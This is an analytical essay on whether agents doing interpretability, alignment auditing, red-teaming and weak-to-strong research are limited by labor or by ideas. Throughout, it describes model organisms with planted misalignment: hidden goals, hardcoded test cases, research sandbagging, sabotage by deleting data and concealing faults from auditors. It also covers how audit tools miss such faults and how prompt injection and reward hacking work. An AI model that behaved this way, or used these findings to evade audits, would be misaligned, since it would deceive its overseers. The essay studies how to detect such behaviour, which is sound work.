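In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided unreliable published answers by using 84 small models built to follow known programs. The models contain 163 components, and each model's program shows what its components should do. Khan and colleagues left out the Mary and John task because of the risk of memorization.

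The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. For example, one model calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". HyVE found that a component's output was very different for "x" than for other letters, and proposed that the component detects "x". HyVE then replaced the component's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and the model behaved almost exactly as if the letter had changed.

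Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the explanations, and the lower of their two scores counted.

| Model running HyVE | Correct category | Description score | Correct account of the task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
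| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

To check the judges, two people scored all four models' explanations of 17 components without knowing which model had written each one. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 between the two people on descriptions and 0.76 between the people and the judges. Both values show good agreement, but the sample covered only ten of the 84 circuits.

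The description score is more informative than the other two measures of quality. There are only five categories, and a rule that called every attention head an "aggregator" and every MLP a "mapper" would be right 64% of the time without any experiments. An agent can also work out the task from the example inputs and outputs it receives. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same Claude model, it described the task as accurately as HyVE did, even though it intervened on the model in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in four.

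Khan and colleagues also removed HyVE's testing stage, so that it answered with its first hypothesis. The description score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini and from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude, but by only 0.01 with GPT-5.4 and Qwen. These differences imply elasticities between 0.03 and 0.19 if testing doubles the work on each component, and lower ones if it more than doubles the work. Switching from Qwen to Gemini made a much larger difference than adding the testing stage did.

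The return was low partly because much of the extra work failed. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's code didn't run, though human raters judged its plans for testing hypotheses the best of the four. Better software around the agent might therefore raise the value of each additional round. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. This is weak evidence that they had enough insight, because a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be wrong or unoriginal.

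Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, uses or appears to use to add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had the highest description score on the small models, explained one correctly. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output resembled the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that performance on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

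Extra rounds clearly helped with one of these components. HyVE first proposed that a head was a main route for the third number, but removing the head didn't reduce accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two stronger heads, which reduced accuracy further. Average scores may therefore hide large gains on a few difficult components, with little or no gain on the many that the agent explains correctly in the first round.

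### Routine analysis and unknown mechanisms

Once someone has found a circuit, agents can already produce a useful first explanation cheaply. HyVE's model fees were 21 to 91 cents per component with the three commercial models, which is less than half a minute of an expert's time costs at $150 an hour. The low elasticities apply to more work on the same component. Using the same agents on twice as many circuits could nearly double the number of useful explanations, provided that people want those circuits explained and can check the results. Neither study measured this, but it seems a more promising use of cheap labor than running more rounds on every component.

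Neither study required the agent to find an unknown mechanism, because people had chosen the behavior, identified the components and supplied the tools before the agent started. Haklay and colleagues' judge also had to choose among published roles, so an agent that discovered a new role could not get credit for it. The closest thing to a discovery was the agent's disagreement with the "previous-token" label, and people had to run a further test to see whether to take it seriously.

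Researchers could instead give agents circuits that nobody has explained and ask them to predict the effect of each intervention before anyone runs it. Correct predictions would be good evidence for an agent's explanation, even without an expert's analysis to compare it with. People would still have to judge whether the explanation contained a new idea or only applied familiar ones, such as copying and backup heads, to another circuit.

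## Auditing agents tested on models with planted faults

Researchers who plant a fault in a model organism know what an auditor should find, whereas published circuit analyses can be wrong. They can also send any number of agents to investigate the same model, each starting from scratch, and measure the fraction that name the fault. This success rate has a meaningful zero, so it can be used directly in the formula for labor elasticity.

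### One hidden goal for people and agents

The best-known test of this kind was first run as a game with people. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score AI answers during training, have about fifty unusual preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. Its goal was to satisfy those preferences.

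Three of the four teams found the goal, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's training data. This suggests that good tools matter a lot, but the evidence is weak. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Agents can start again with no memory of it, so in July 2025 Anthropic gave the game to its investigator agent. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and read its activations. According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on the work, each investigation took three to eight hours. A single investigation found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions (10–13% according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*).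 The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis.

Anthropic then ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. According to Boyer's notes, the outer agent started with ten reports.

If the outer agent always recognized a correct answer, the formula for repeated attempts would show how many investigations it needed:

1 − 0.87^N = 0.42, so N = ln(0.58) / ln(0.87) ≈ 3.9

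Four independent investigations should therefore have been enough if each had a 13% chance of being correct, or about five if each had a 10% chance. With ten investigations at 13%, the chance that at least one was correct is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%.

If the ten reports came from runs with a 13% success rate, most of the shortfall must have arisen after the investigations, when the outer agent had one or two correct reports among eight or nine wrong ones. Shared blind spots don't explain it, because every investigation started from the same state and examined the same model, so the 13% already reflects any blind spots the agents share. When the outer agent had a correct report, it apparently used it only about 56% of the time (0.42/0.75), or less often if it sometimes worked out the goal from partial clues in the wrong ones.

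Ten times the labor multiplied success by 3.2, which gives an elasticity of about 0.51. The true figure is slightly lower because the outer agent's work added to the labor. With perfect recognition, the elasticity would have been about 0.76. Both figures are well above the near-zero elasticities for extra rounds on a circuit component, perhaps because a fresh investigation can start from a different hypothesis, while extra rounds often continue with the same one. There was also much more room for improvement, since a single investigation usually failed.

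With a perfect reader, ten of the agent's investigations would have matched the human teams' success rate of three out of four, but four teams are far too few to give a reliable rate for humans. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for the test. It took measures against overfitting but warns that the results may still be unrepresentative.

### Faults that someone has already described

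Anthropic's second agent had an easier task. It received a written description of a behavior and had to build a test that distinguishes a model with the behavior from one without it. VentureBeat reports that the agent succeeded in 44 of 50 runs (88%), with five runs on each of ten models.

The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors. Boyer's notes list self-promotion, hardcoding test cases (writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem) and research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly). The difference between 88% and 13% suggests that agents find it much easier to test a hypothesis than to come up with the right one, but the planted faults also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

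The third agent red-teamed the same kind of model without knowing the fault. According to Boyer's notes, it tried each of 255 starting instructions twice, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning of the 510 conversations. The agent found seven of the ten faults. Somebody still had to review the transcripts. The task was also easier than it sounds because Anthropic had planted the faults through secret instructions, and the agent sometimes managed to identify the fault from those instructions.

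This agent struggled with the same faults as the test-building agent. Anthropic also ran the investigator on the same ten faults, 50 times each, with only chat tools. It too failed to identify hardcoding and research sandbagging. If it never succeeded in 50 runs on a fault, its chance of success per run was probably below 6%.

One possible reason, based on Boyer's notes, is that the red-teaming agent's coding problems were not very hard. A model that hardcodes answers only when a problem is impossible will behave normally on easy ones, so a laboratory could run thousands of such conversations without seeing the fault. A one-sentence suggestion to try an impossible problem would probably help more than all of those conversations.

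### What a tool is worth in repeated runs

*AuditBench* lets readers compare the value of a better tool with that of more runs. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for 11,648 runs in all. The agent always used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and wrote 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses at the fault. A run counted as a success if a classifier, given the planted fault, matched it to any of the ten.

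With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a "scaffolded" version of text completion, raised this to 58.0%. In text completion, the audited model continues a piece of raw text instead of replying to a user, so it may reveal things it has learned not to say in a chat. In the scaffolded version, a second model writes a varied set of openings for it to continue, and the agent receives all the results.

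To convert a tool's value into runs, let p₀ be the success rate without the tool and p₁ the rate with it. The number of ordinary runs that would do as well as one run with the tool is

N = ln(1 − p₁) / ln(1 − p₀)

This again assumes somebody recognizes the right answer when it appears. One planted fault was skepticism toward AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The table gives the results for a model that learned this fault from invented documents, with N rounded up to whole runs.

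| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 | Equivalent runs with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 | 11 |
| Activation oracle | 14 | 33 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 | 43 |

An activation oracle is a model that describes another model's activations in plain language. One run with it was about as useful as 33 runs without it, so the tool replaced a lot of labor. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped by showing the agent features for AI governance and regulation, and the agent then asked about AI policy until it found the bias. Much of the value of these tools probably came from directing the agent's search, as a good human suggestion would.

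The figure of 33 is very uncertain because it depends on a single success in 16 runs. The usual 95% interval for that success rate is about 0.2% to 30%, which would make the oracle equivalent to anywhere from 6 to about 1,300 runs. In their March 2026 blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues still reported a 0% success rate for the agent on this fault without tools, which would have left the number of equivalent runs undefined.

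This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools. They tuned the tools using quick checks of whether the output was informative, rather than full audits, but the tools may still do better on this model than on a new one.

More runs also produce more wrong answers. Thirty-three runs produce 330 guesses, while one run with the oracle produces only ten. On average, only about two of the 33 runs include the correct answer. The classifier can pick it out because it has the answer, but a real auditor would have to test the guesses. Agents could do much of that testing, though the outer agent in Anthropic's game seems to have lost nearly half of the correct answers it received.

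If an agent has no chance of finding a fault without a tool, more runs without it won't help. Another fault, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, is close to this case. An agent that never claims to work at Anthropic will never see the fault, and the agent with chat alone rarely found it. None of the tools that read or change activations helped. A scaffolded tool that has the audited model write the user's messages raised success to 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the researchers had planted the fault. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then made the same claim in its own chats.

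It is hard to show that a success rate is exactly zero. An agent that finds a fault in 17% of runs will still miss it in every one of 16 runs about one time in twenty. A research agenda can therefore look limited by insight when it needs a few dozen more attempts.

Applying the formula to the averages for all 56 models underestimates how many ordinary runs the best tool is worth. It gives only two, because 1 − 0.645² is 58.4%. But some faults are much harder to find than others. The agent found one, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, deferring to users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. A second run adds almost nothing in the easy cases and not much in the nearly impossible ones, so it raises the average less than the formula predicts.

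For a better measurement, researchers could count how many of the benchmark's 56 models the agent gets right at least once in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs. If the count kept rising, auditing would look labor-limited over that range. If it soon leveled off, more runs of the same agent would help little.

### Evidence that agents fail to use

A tool can reveal a fault without helping the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool without an agent by asking a judge model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the fault. Many tools that passed this test added little to the agent's success rate. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

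Agents often used a tool too little. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had plain text completion and had to write its own openings, it never used the tool. The agent with this plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained faults that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. It also misused a tool that forces the model to begin its answer with particular words, often choosing words the model would probably have said anyway.

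Scaffolding therefore helps partly by adding labor, because a second model writes many more prompts and the audited model answers all of them. But somebody also had to realize that this was a good use of labor. The agent's own tokens stayed at 25,000 while this other work increased, so the tool alone can't account for the rise from 35.5% to 58.0%.

Giving the agent more evidence sometimes lowered its success rate. With summaries of conversations from Petri, the red-teaming tool, the rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The agent identified the fault in the model that deferred to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified the fault in the animal-welfare model in only 37, down from 60. In runs with the summaries, the agent questioned the model roughly a third as often, and in half of those runs it asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the fault.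 Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so they didn't suit these models. Another tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3% because the model often reported faults it didn't have.

In other cases the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model that becomes steadily peppier during a conversation, the Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent called it sycophancy.

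In these last cases the agent lacked a hypothesis rather than evidence, and a more capable model might have supplied one. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less scaffolding. People can supply hypotheses too. In January 2026 Anthropic had a human auditor work with an auditing agent to predict which of five models were saboteurs. Three of the models sabotaged work inside the company, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide what they did. Comparing such a pair with the agent working alone is a direct way to measure what human judgment adds. One game of this size would not be enough, because someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing them all correctly.

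### How planted faults differ from natural ones

How researchers plant a fault greatly affects how easy it is to find. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models in *AuditBench* and in 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models learned their fault from documents and then trained on examples of not confessing. The hardest learned it from chats, and their later training also penalized confessions.

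On the hardest models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models, regardless of how they were trained not to confess. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own fault will write similar documents when given raw text to continue. A fault that arises naturally may not come from such documents, so the tool's advantage could disappear in a real audit.

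Planted faults may also leave clearer traces inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that training on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. Faults that arise gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely. If so, tools that read activations would look better on model organisms than on ordinary models, yet even on model organisms they did worse than scaffolded prompting.

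The benchmark's rules also help the agent. It can assume there is a fault to find, and nine wrong guesses don't count against it if the tenth is right. A real auditor has to consider that a model may have no serious fault, or several. Anthropic's game with the saboteurs was more realistic in this respect because two of the five models were harmless.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train their models not to confess. The document-trained models admitted their fault in about 51% of tests before this training, and the stronger method reduced this to about 2%. Many natural faults are probably not hidden so deliberately. The original model also had flaws, and an agent gets no credit for reporting them, even though audits are meant to find real flaws.

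A benchmark of this kind can contain only faults that somebody has already thought of, and each fault in *AuditBench* can be described in one sentence. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that auditing should become a science in which researchers improve a measurable score. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects in a comment that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones.

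The benchmark can still be used to compare tools and measure the return on more runs, but Ngo's objection limits what we could conclude about the insight view from a high score. To find the planted faults, an agent has to choose the right idea from those people already have, and even this can go wrong, as it did for the agent that mistook pep for sycophancy. If a natural fault fits none of the existing ideas, thousands of agents could see it in their transcripts and all report it as something more familiar.

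## Automated red-teaming and the number of distinct failures found

Red-teaming agents also search for bad behavior in ordinary models, where nobody knows how many faults there are. The agents can hold almost any number of conversations with a model, and they will find more bad replies as they hold more of them. Developers mostly want to learn about kinds of failure they haven't seen, because ten thousand examples of one fault usually call for the same fix as ten.

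In an early example of automated red-teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. This made test questions very easy to produce, so it began to matter how different they were from each other.

### How Petri searches

Petri, Anthropic's red-teaming tool, starts each audit from a written scenario called a seed instruction. In one seed, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them. The auditor invents the remaining details and the results of any tools the tested model calls. If the model refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. The judge scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

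For the first Petri release in October 2025, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five different models took turns as auditor, which gave 555 transcripts per tested model, and all five scored every transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and used two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per tested model. The second run therefore had about a third fewer transcripts per model but covered 63% more scenarios. Anthropic added the seeds because it expected a larger and more varied library to make audits more likely to uncover unfamiliar failures.

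More work within each conversation seemed less useful. In a 2025 pilot with Claude Sonnet 4, audits took two to three times as long when the model used extended reasoning, but they didn't produce higher scores for misaligned behavior.

With Petri 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. This version lets users change the auditor and the tested model's setup separately. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the system prompt and software the model would have in real use. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool has over 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, each audit runs for up to 30 turns, and a full run takes a few hours.

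Anthropic reported average scores for each model rather than a count of distinct failures. Running more conversations makes an average more precise. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a study of how training data affects behavior, ran 1,500 Petri audits on each version of a model and could detect differences as small as 0.12 points on a 10-point scale. But even a precise average doesn't show whether the bad transcripts contain many different failures or repeat the same one.

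### Searching over categories of request

Many automated methods look for a single prompt that makes a model misbehave, and they often find wording that no real user would type. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searched for whole categories of request instead. One category was requests in Chinese for a detailed timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years. Llama 3.1 8B often answered these with predictions that AI would rule or wipe out humanity. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China in an essay about the Spring Festival.

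In this method, one model writes categories of requests and a second writes requests that fit them. Rahn and colleagues trained both on 1.4 million publicly available user requests so that the results would resemble real use. The tested model answers 16 requests from a category. Another model scores how badly each answer breaks a given principle, such as not claiming a personal history, and the category's score is the average of these scores.

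Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of finding high-scoring categories. The first trains the category writer with reinforcement learning. The second keeps the five worst exchanges so far, has Claude describe what the requests have in common, and then tries variations on that description. They compared both with random sampling of categories, allowing each method 102,400 requests. For a principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best random category for Llama scored 2.9, while the two searches reached 11.7 and 10.9. The units are arbitrary, but the gap is large, and it came from choosing better requests, since each method was allowed the same number.

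The second method found high-scoring categories with far fewer requests than the first, but its final scores were usually slightly lower. Each search converged quickly on a category close to its starting point, so Rahn and colleagues ran 15 in parallel from different starting points. Starting afresh had also helped in Anthropic's auditing game. The comparison with random sampling used only the best category from each run, so it doesn't show how many distinct failures 102,400 requests can find.

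### The discovery curve

Researchers can measure this by plotting the number of distinct failures against the number of conversations. This discovery curve is steep at first, when nearly every failure is new, and flattens as repeats accumulate. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies their methods to machine learning and traces the main estimator to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

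The estimator, called Good–Turing, uses the failures that have appeared exactly once. If there are many of these, the search has probably just missed many others that are about as rare. With n conversations and f₁ kinds of failure seen once, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is approximately

f₁ / n

Suppose agents hold 1,000 conversations, and 200 of them contain a failure. People sort these failures into 40 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Another 100 conversations should produce about 20 more failures but only about one new kind.

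A second formula, published by Anne Chao in 1984, estimates the total number of kinds from those seen once and those seen twice (f₂). With D for the number of distinct kinds found so far, it gives

D + f₁² / (2f₂) = 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52

This is a lower bound, so at least 12 kinds probably remain unseen.

The kinds seen once also give the labor elasticity, if the number of conversations measures labor. Each new conversation adds about f₁/n kinds, so

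elasticity ≈ (f₁/n) × (n/D) = f₁/D

In the example, this is 12/40, or 0.30. The table continues the invented example to smaller and larger searches.

| Conversations | Failures | Distinct kinds | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind | Elasticity of distinct kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8% | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.30 |
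| 10,000 | 2,000 | 58 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.09 |

The count of failures has an elasticity of 1 throughout, so a laboratory that tracked only this count could not tell that its search was running out of new kinds of failure.

The estimate depends on how people sort failures into kinds. If they count two wordings of the same failure as separate kinds, each may appear only once, which makes the search look less complete than it is. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes this problem in its use of the estimator. A judge's false alarms can have the same effect if they all look different.

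The formula also assumes that every conversation comes from the same source, so it estimates what the same agents would find next with the same seeds. If no seed gives the model a chance to collude with another AI, for example, the curve can become flat without anyone learning whether the model would collude.

### A curve from real coding sessions

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) measured how often new kinds of failure appeared in about 5,000 sessions in which people used AI coding agents. A language model described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. As Li and colleagues drew sessions at random, the chance that the next one would contain a new kind of failure fell slowly, from about 15% at the start to below 10%.

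The elasticity is the current rate of discovery divided by the average rate so far. When the chance that a conversation would reveal a new kind of failure had fallen to 10%, the average rate was between 10% and 15%, so the elasticity was still at least 0.67. By this measure, more conversations were still very useful.

Two features of the data help explain the high figure. The starting rate of 15% implies roughly 750 failing sessions, an average of fewer than two for each of the 538 categories. If the categories had been broader, new ones would have stopped appearing sooner. The sessions also came from real users with different projects, and agents working from 181 seeds may not produce as much variety.

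The number of distinct failures could also grow more slowly. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one field of use, the number of recurring failure modes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At that rate, each tenfold increase in failures would add about the same number of new kinds. Existing catalogues of errors can't test this conjecture because, according to the paper, they report only final counts.

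Rare failures are a good reason to keep sampling after the discovery curve looks flat. If a prompt causes a failure once in 1,000 replies, it takes about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) suggests using a few replies per prompt to predict which apparently safe prompts are worth sampling many more times. The curve also counts a trivial failure and a catastrophic one equally. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, sampling can't put an upper bound on the expected harm from failures too rare to detect.

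Checking can use up much of the labor that agents save. With perfect labels, Li and colleagues' method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new failure was below 10%. When a cheap, imperfect labeler did most of the labeling, the method needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. This cut careful checking by about 70% but required almost three times as many sessions. That is worthwhile if agents are cheap and expert reviewers are scarce, so extra labor can partly relieve a limit on evaluation.

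### Successful attacks and new classes of failure

Much research on attacks reports a success rate, the share of attempts that make a model do something it shouldn't. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a model trained for red-teaming had a much higher average success rate than human red-teamers on one set of tests. This is strong evidence that automated attackers have become effective. But an attacker can have a high success rate by using the same weakness repeatedly, so researchers also need to count distinct weaknesses.

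*AutoPI* (2026) shows how far the attack success rate and the number of distinct vulnerabilities can diverge. It tested three defenses against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to redirect the agent. The defenses each removed between 7.3% and 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked. The defense that lowered the success rate most removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities.

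Variety also matters for repairing models, because developers train them on the attacks that red-teaming finds. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which researchers added automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training. The model then became more vulnerable to an unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Counts of distinct failures can also mislead, because larger samples of errors usually contain more kinds. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which groups models' errors into clusters, found that models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86) and interprets this as a sign of more varied weaknesses. It may be, but a model that makes more errors in the same number of tests also provides more errors to cluster. Clustering the same number of errors from each model would be a fairer comparison.

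### Who supplies the new ideas

Anthropic found in 2025 that models were good at turning one seed into a set of similar ones, although people still had to think of the original. Agents can therefore generate many conversations easily, but many of those conversations explore the same idea. Anthropic's researchers said that most of their time writing seeds for Petri 2.0 went into listing possible behaviors and scenarios. They drew on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues, then discarded ideas that seemed redundant. If that is typical, the slow part of red-teaming is coming up with something different to test.

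Early versions of Petri's auditor produced leading questions and obviously artificial scenarios. Even after improvements, it used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in ordinary chats with models, and it included 5.8 times as many questions per message. This repetitive wording suggests that a thousand audits are less varied than a thousand conversations with real users, though it doesn't prove that the auditor missed failures.

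Researchers who use Petri often adjust the seeds, which makes their results harder to compare. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept only 101 of 173 seeds because the rest had little to do with misalignment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) added 12 reworded seeds to 12 originals to make its results depend less on exact phrasing, but rewording can't add a kind of scenario that the library lacks. Chen and colleagues had the auditor invent a new scenario for each audit, but people had already specified the failure to look for.

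In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much an auditor gains from outside information. They used Petri to look for reward hacking, in this case cheating on impossible coding tasks. They ran about 20 audits per condition for each of four pairings of auditor and tested model. In some audits, the auditor could read transcripts of the tested model attempting a benchmark of such tasks. This raised the reward-hacking score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10.

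The auditors had also received the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what it tests. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, most of the increase remained. A short description of how to look for a failure therefore helped almost as much as a large collection of examples, without more audits. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one of them.

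This fits the view that red-teaming agents are short of ideas, but the evidence is fairly narrow. The benefit of the transcripts disappeared when Slater and colleagues described reward hacking differently, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests. And the failure that the abstract helped the auditors provoke was already known. To test whether agents can supply new ideas themselves, researchers could run equal numbers of conversations from agent-written and human-written seeds, then count the kinds of failure that only one set reveals.

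## Agent teams on weak-to-strong supervision

Red-teaming agents look for faults in existing models. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) has to find a way to train a better model, so its success depends more directly on having good ideas. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported on two teams of nine AARs that worked on the same problem. Every agent in one team received a suggestion about where to start, and the other team received none.

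### The problem and its score

In weak-to-strong supervision, a large student model learns from a small teacher model's imperfect labels. As EleutherAI describes the usual setup, a copy of the student trains on the correct labels to set a ceiling for what the student could achieve.

The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that does worse than its teacher, at 58%, has a PGR of −0.10. In this example, each percentage point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so a little luck on the test can change the score noticeably.

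Wen and colleagues used two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. They also prepared two other tasks, checking answers to math problems and checking computer code. Each test set included questions that were harder than the training questions or came from different sources.

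### Two researchers and nine agents

To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The methods were training on the weak labels, training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, drawing out the student's own knowledge without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task.

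The nine agents with suggested directions, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after 800 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

This comparison favors the agents. The researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the baselines and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison", which seems right.

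But 0.23 isn't a sign of careless work. When EleutherAI tried several alternatives to the basic method, only one showed even possible signs of a consistent benefit. The agents also achieved a much higher score for about the same price as human researchers. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, 112 hours would cost $16,800 before any computing. A fairer test would give experts 800 hours and the same access to scores, and ask them for new methods.

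These figures don't isolate the effect of more labor, because people worked the 112 hours and agents worked the 800. The score rose 4.2-fold while hours rose 7.1-fold, which gives a labor elasticity of ln(4.2)/ln(7.1), or about 0.73, but that number also includes the effect of switching from people to agents.

The agents' own progress is a little more informative. Over the whole run, their best score rose by an average of 0.09 per 100 hours, and each 0.01 cost about $240. Wen and colleagues plot the best score so far against total hours worked, which limits what we can conclude. Such a curve can't fall, even while the agents are finding nothing, and it has to flatten as it approaches 1, however good the agents are. We also can't tell from it whether a slowdown comes from duplicated work or from ideas becoming harder to find.

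The curve shows that with more work, this team's results improved well beyond those of the tuned versions of published methods, but it doesn't show what a tenth agent would have added. Measuring that would require comparing teams of different sizes, as Trammell proposes.

### Nine agents with and without directions

In this experiment, the second team comes closest to testing whether labor or insight is the limit, because it had the same number of agents and the same tools as the first team but no suggested directions.

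The directions were deliberately vague. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent received a suggestion to use interpretability tools and another to reweight the training data. Jack Clark (2026) quotes a third direction in *Import AI 454*: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". The agents still had to come up with the methods themselves, and they could read each other's findings.

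Anthropic reports that the undirected team also did much better than the human baseline of 0.23, with a final score almost three times as high, or just under 0.69. The directed team improved faster and ended at 0.97, so its gain over the baseline was at least 60% larger than the undirected team's.

Wen and colleagues think the undirected agents did worse because they crowded into a few ideas. To measure this, they had Claude sort each proposed method into one of eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, or data filtering. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

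H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working in a given family. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training, two on combining several models and one on distillation, it is 1.22 bits. The undirected team's entropy fell quickly as the agents converged on self-training and a few other approaches, while the directed team stayed spread out.

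Some of this difference is automatic, since agents with different starting points begin in different families. But the directed agents were free to converge and could all see which methods were scoring well, so a short suggestion at the start had a real effect in keeping them apart for so long.

The nine vague suggestions, which would take a researcher perhaps an afternoon to write, had the same effect as a large increase in labor. To raise its score from 0.69 to 0.97, the undirected team would have needed about twice as many hours if its labor elasticity had been 0.5, and more than five times as many if it had been 0.2. If it had run out of ideas altogether, no number of extra hours would have been enough.

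The undirected team was probably not short of insight, in the sense of needing a new concept. Two of the three known suggestions point to approaches that were already familiar, and the third combines two such approaches. A manager who told nine researchers to work on different things would have provided much of the same help. On this reading, the undirected agents were mostly duplicating each other's work, and the directions made the same labor more productive.

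The directions may also have contained some expertise, because the people who wrote them knew which kinds of methods were plausible. Wen and colleagues didn't test a third team with random directions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this expertise from the effect of variety.

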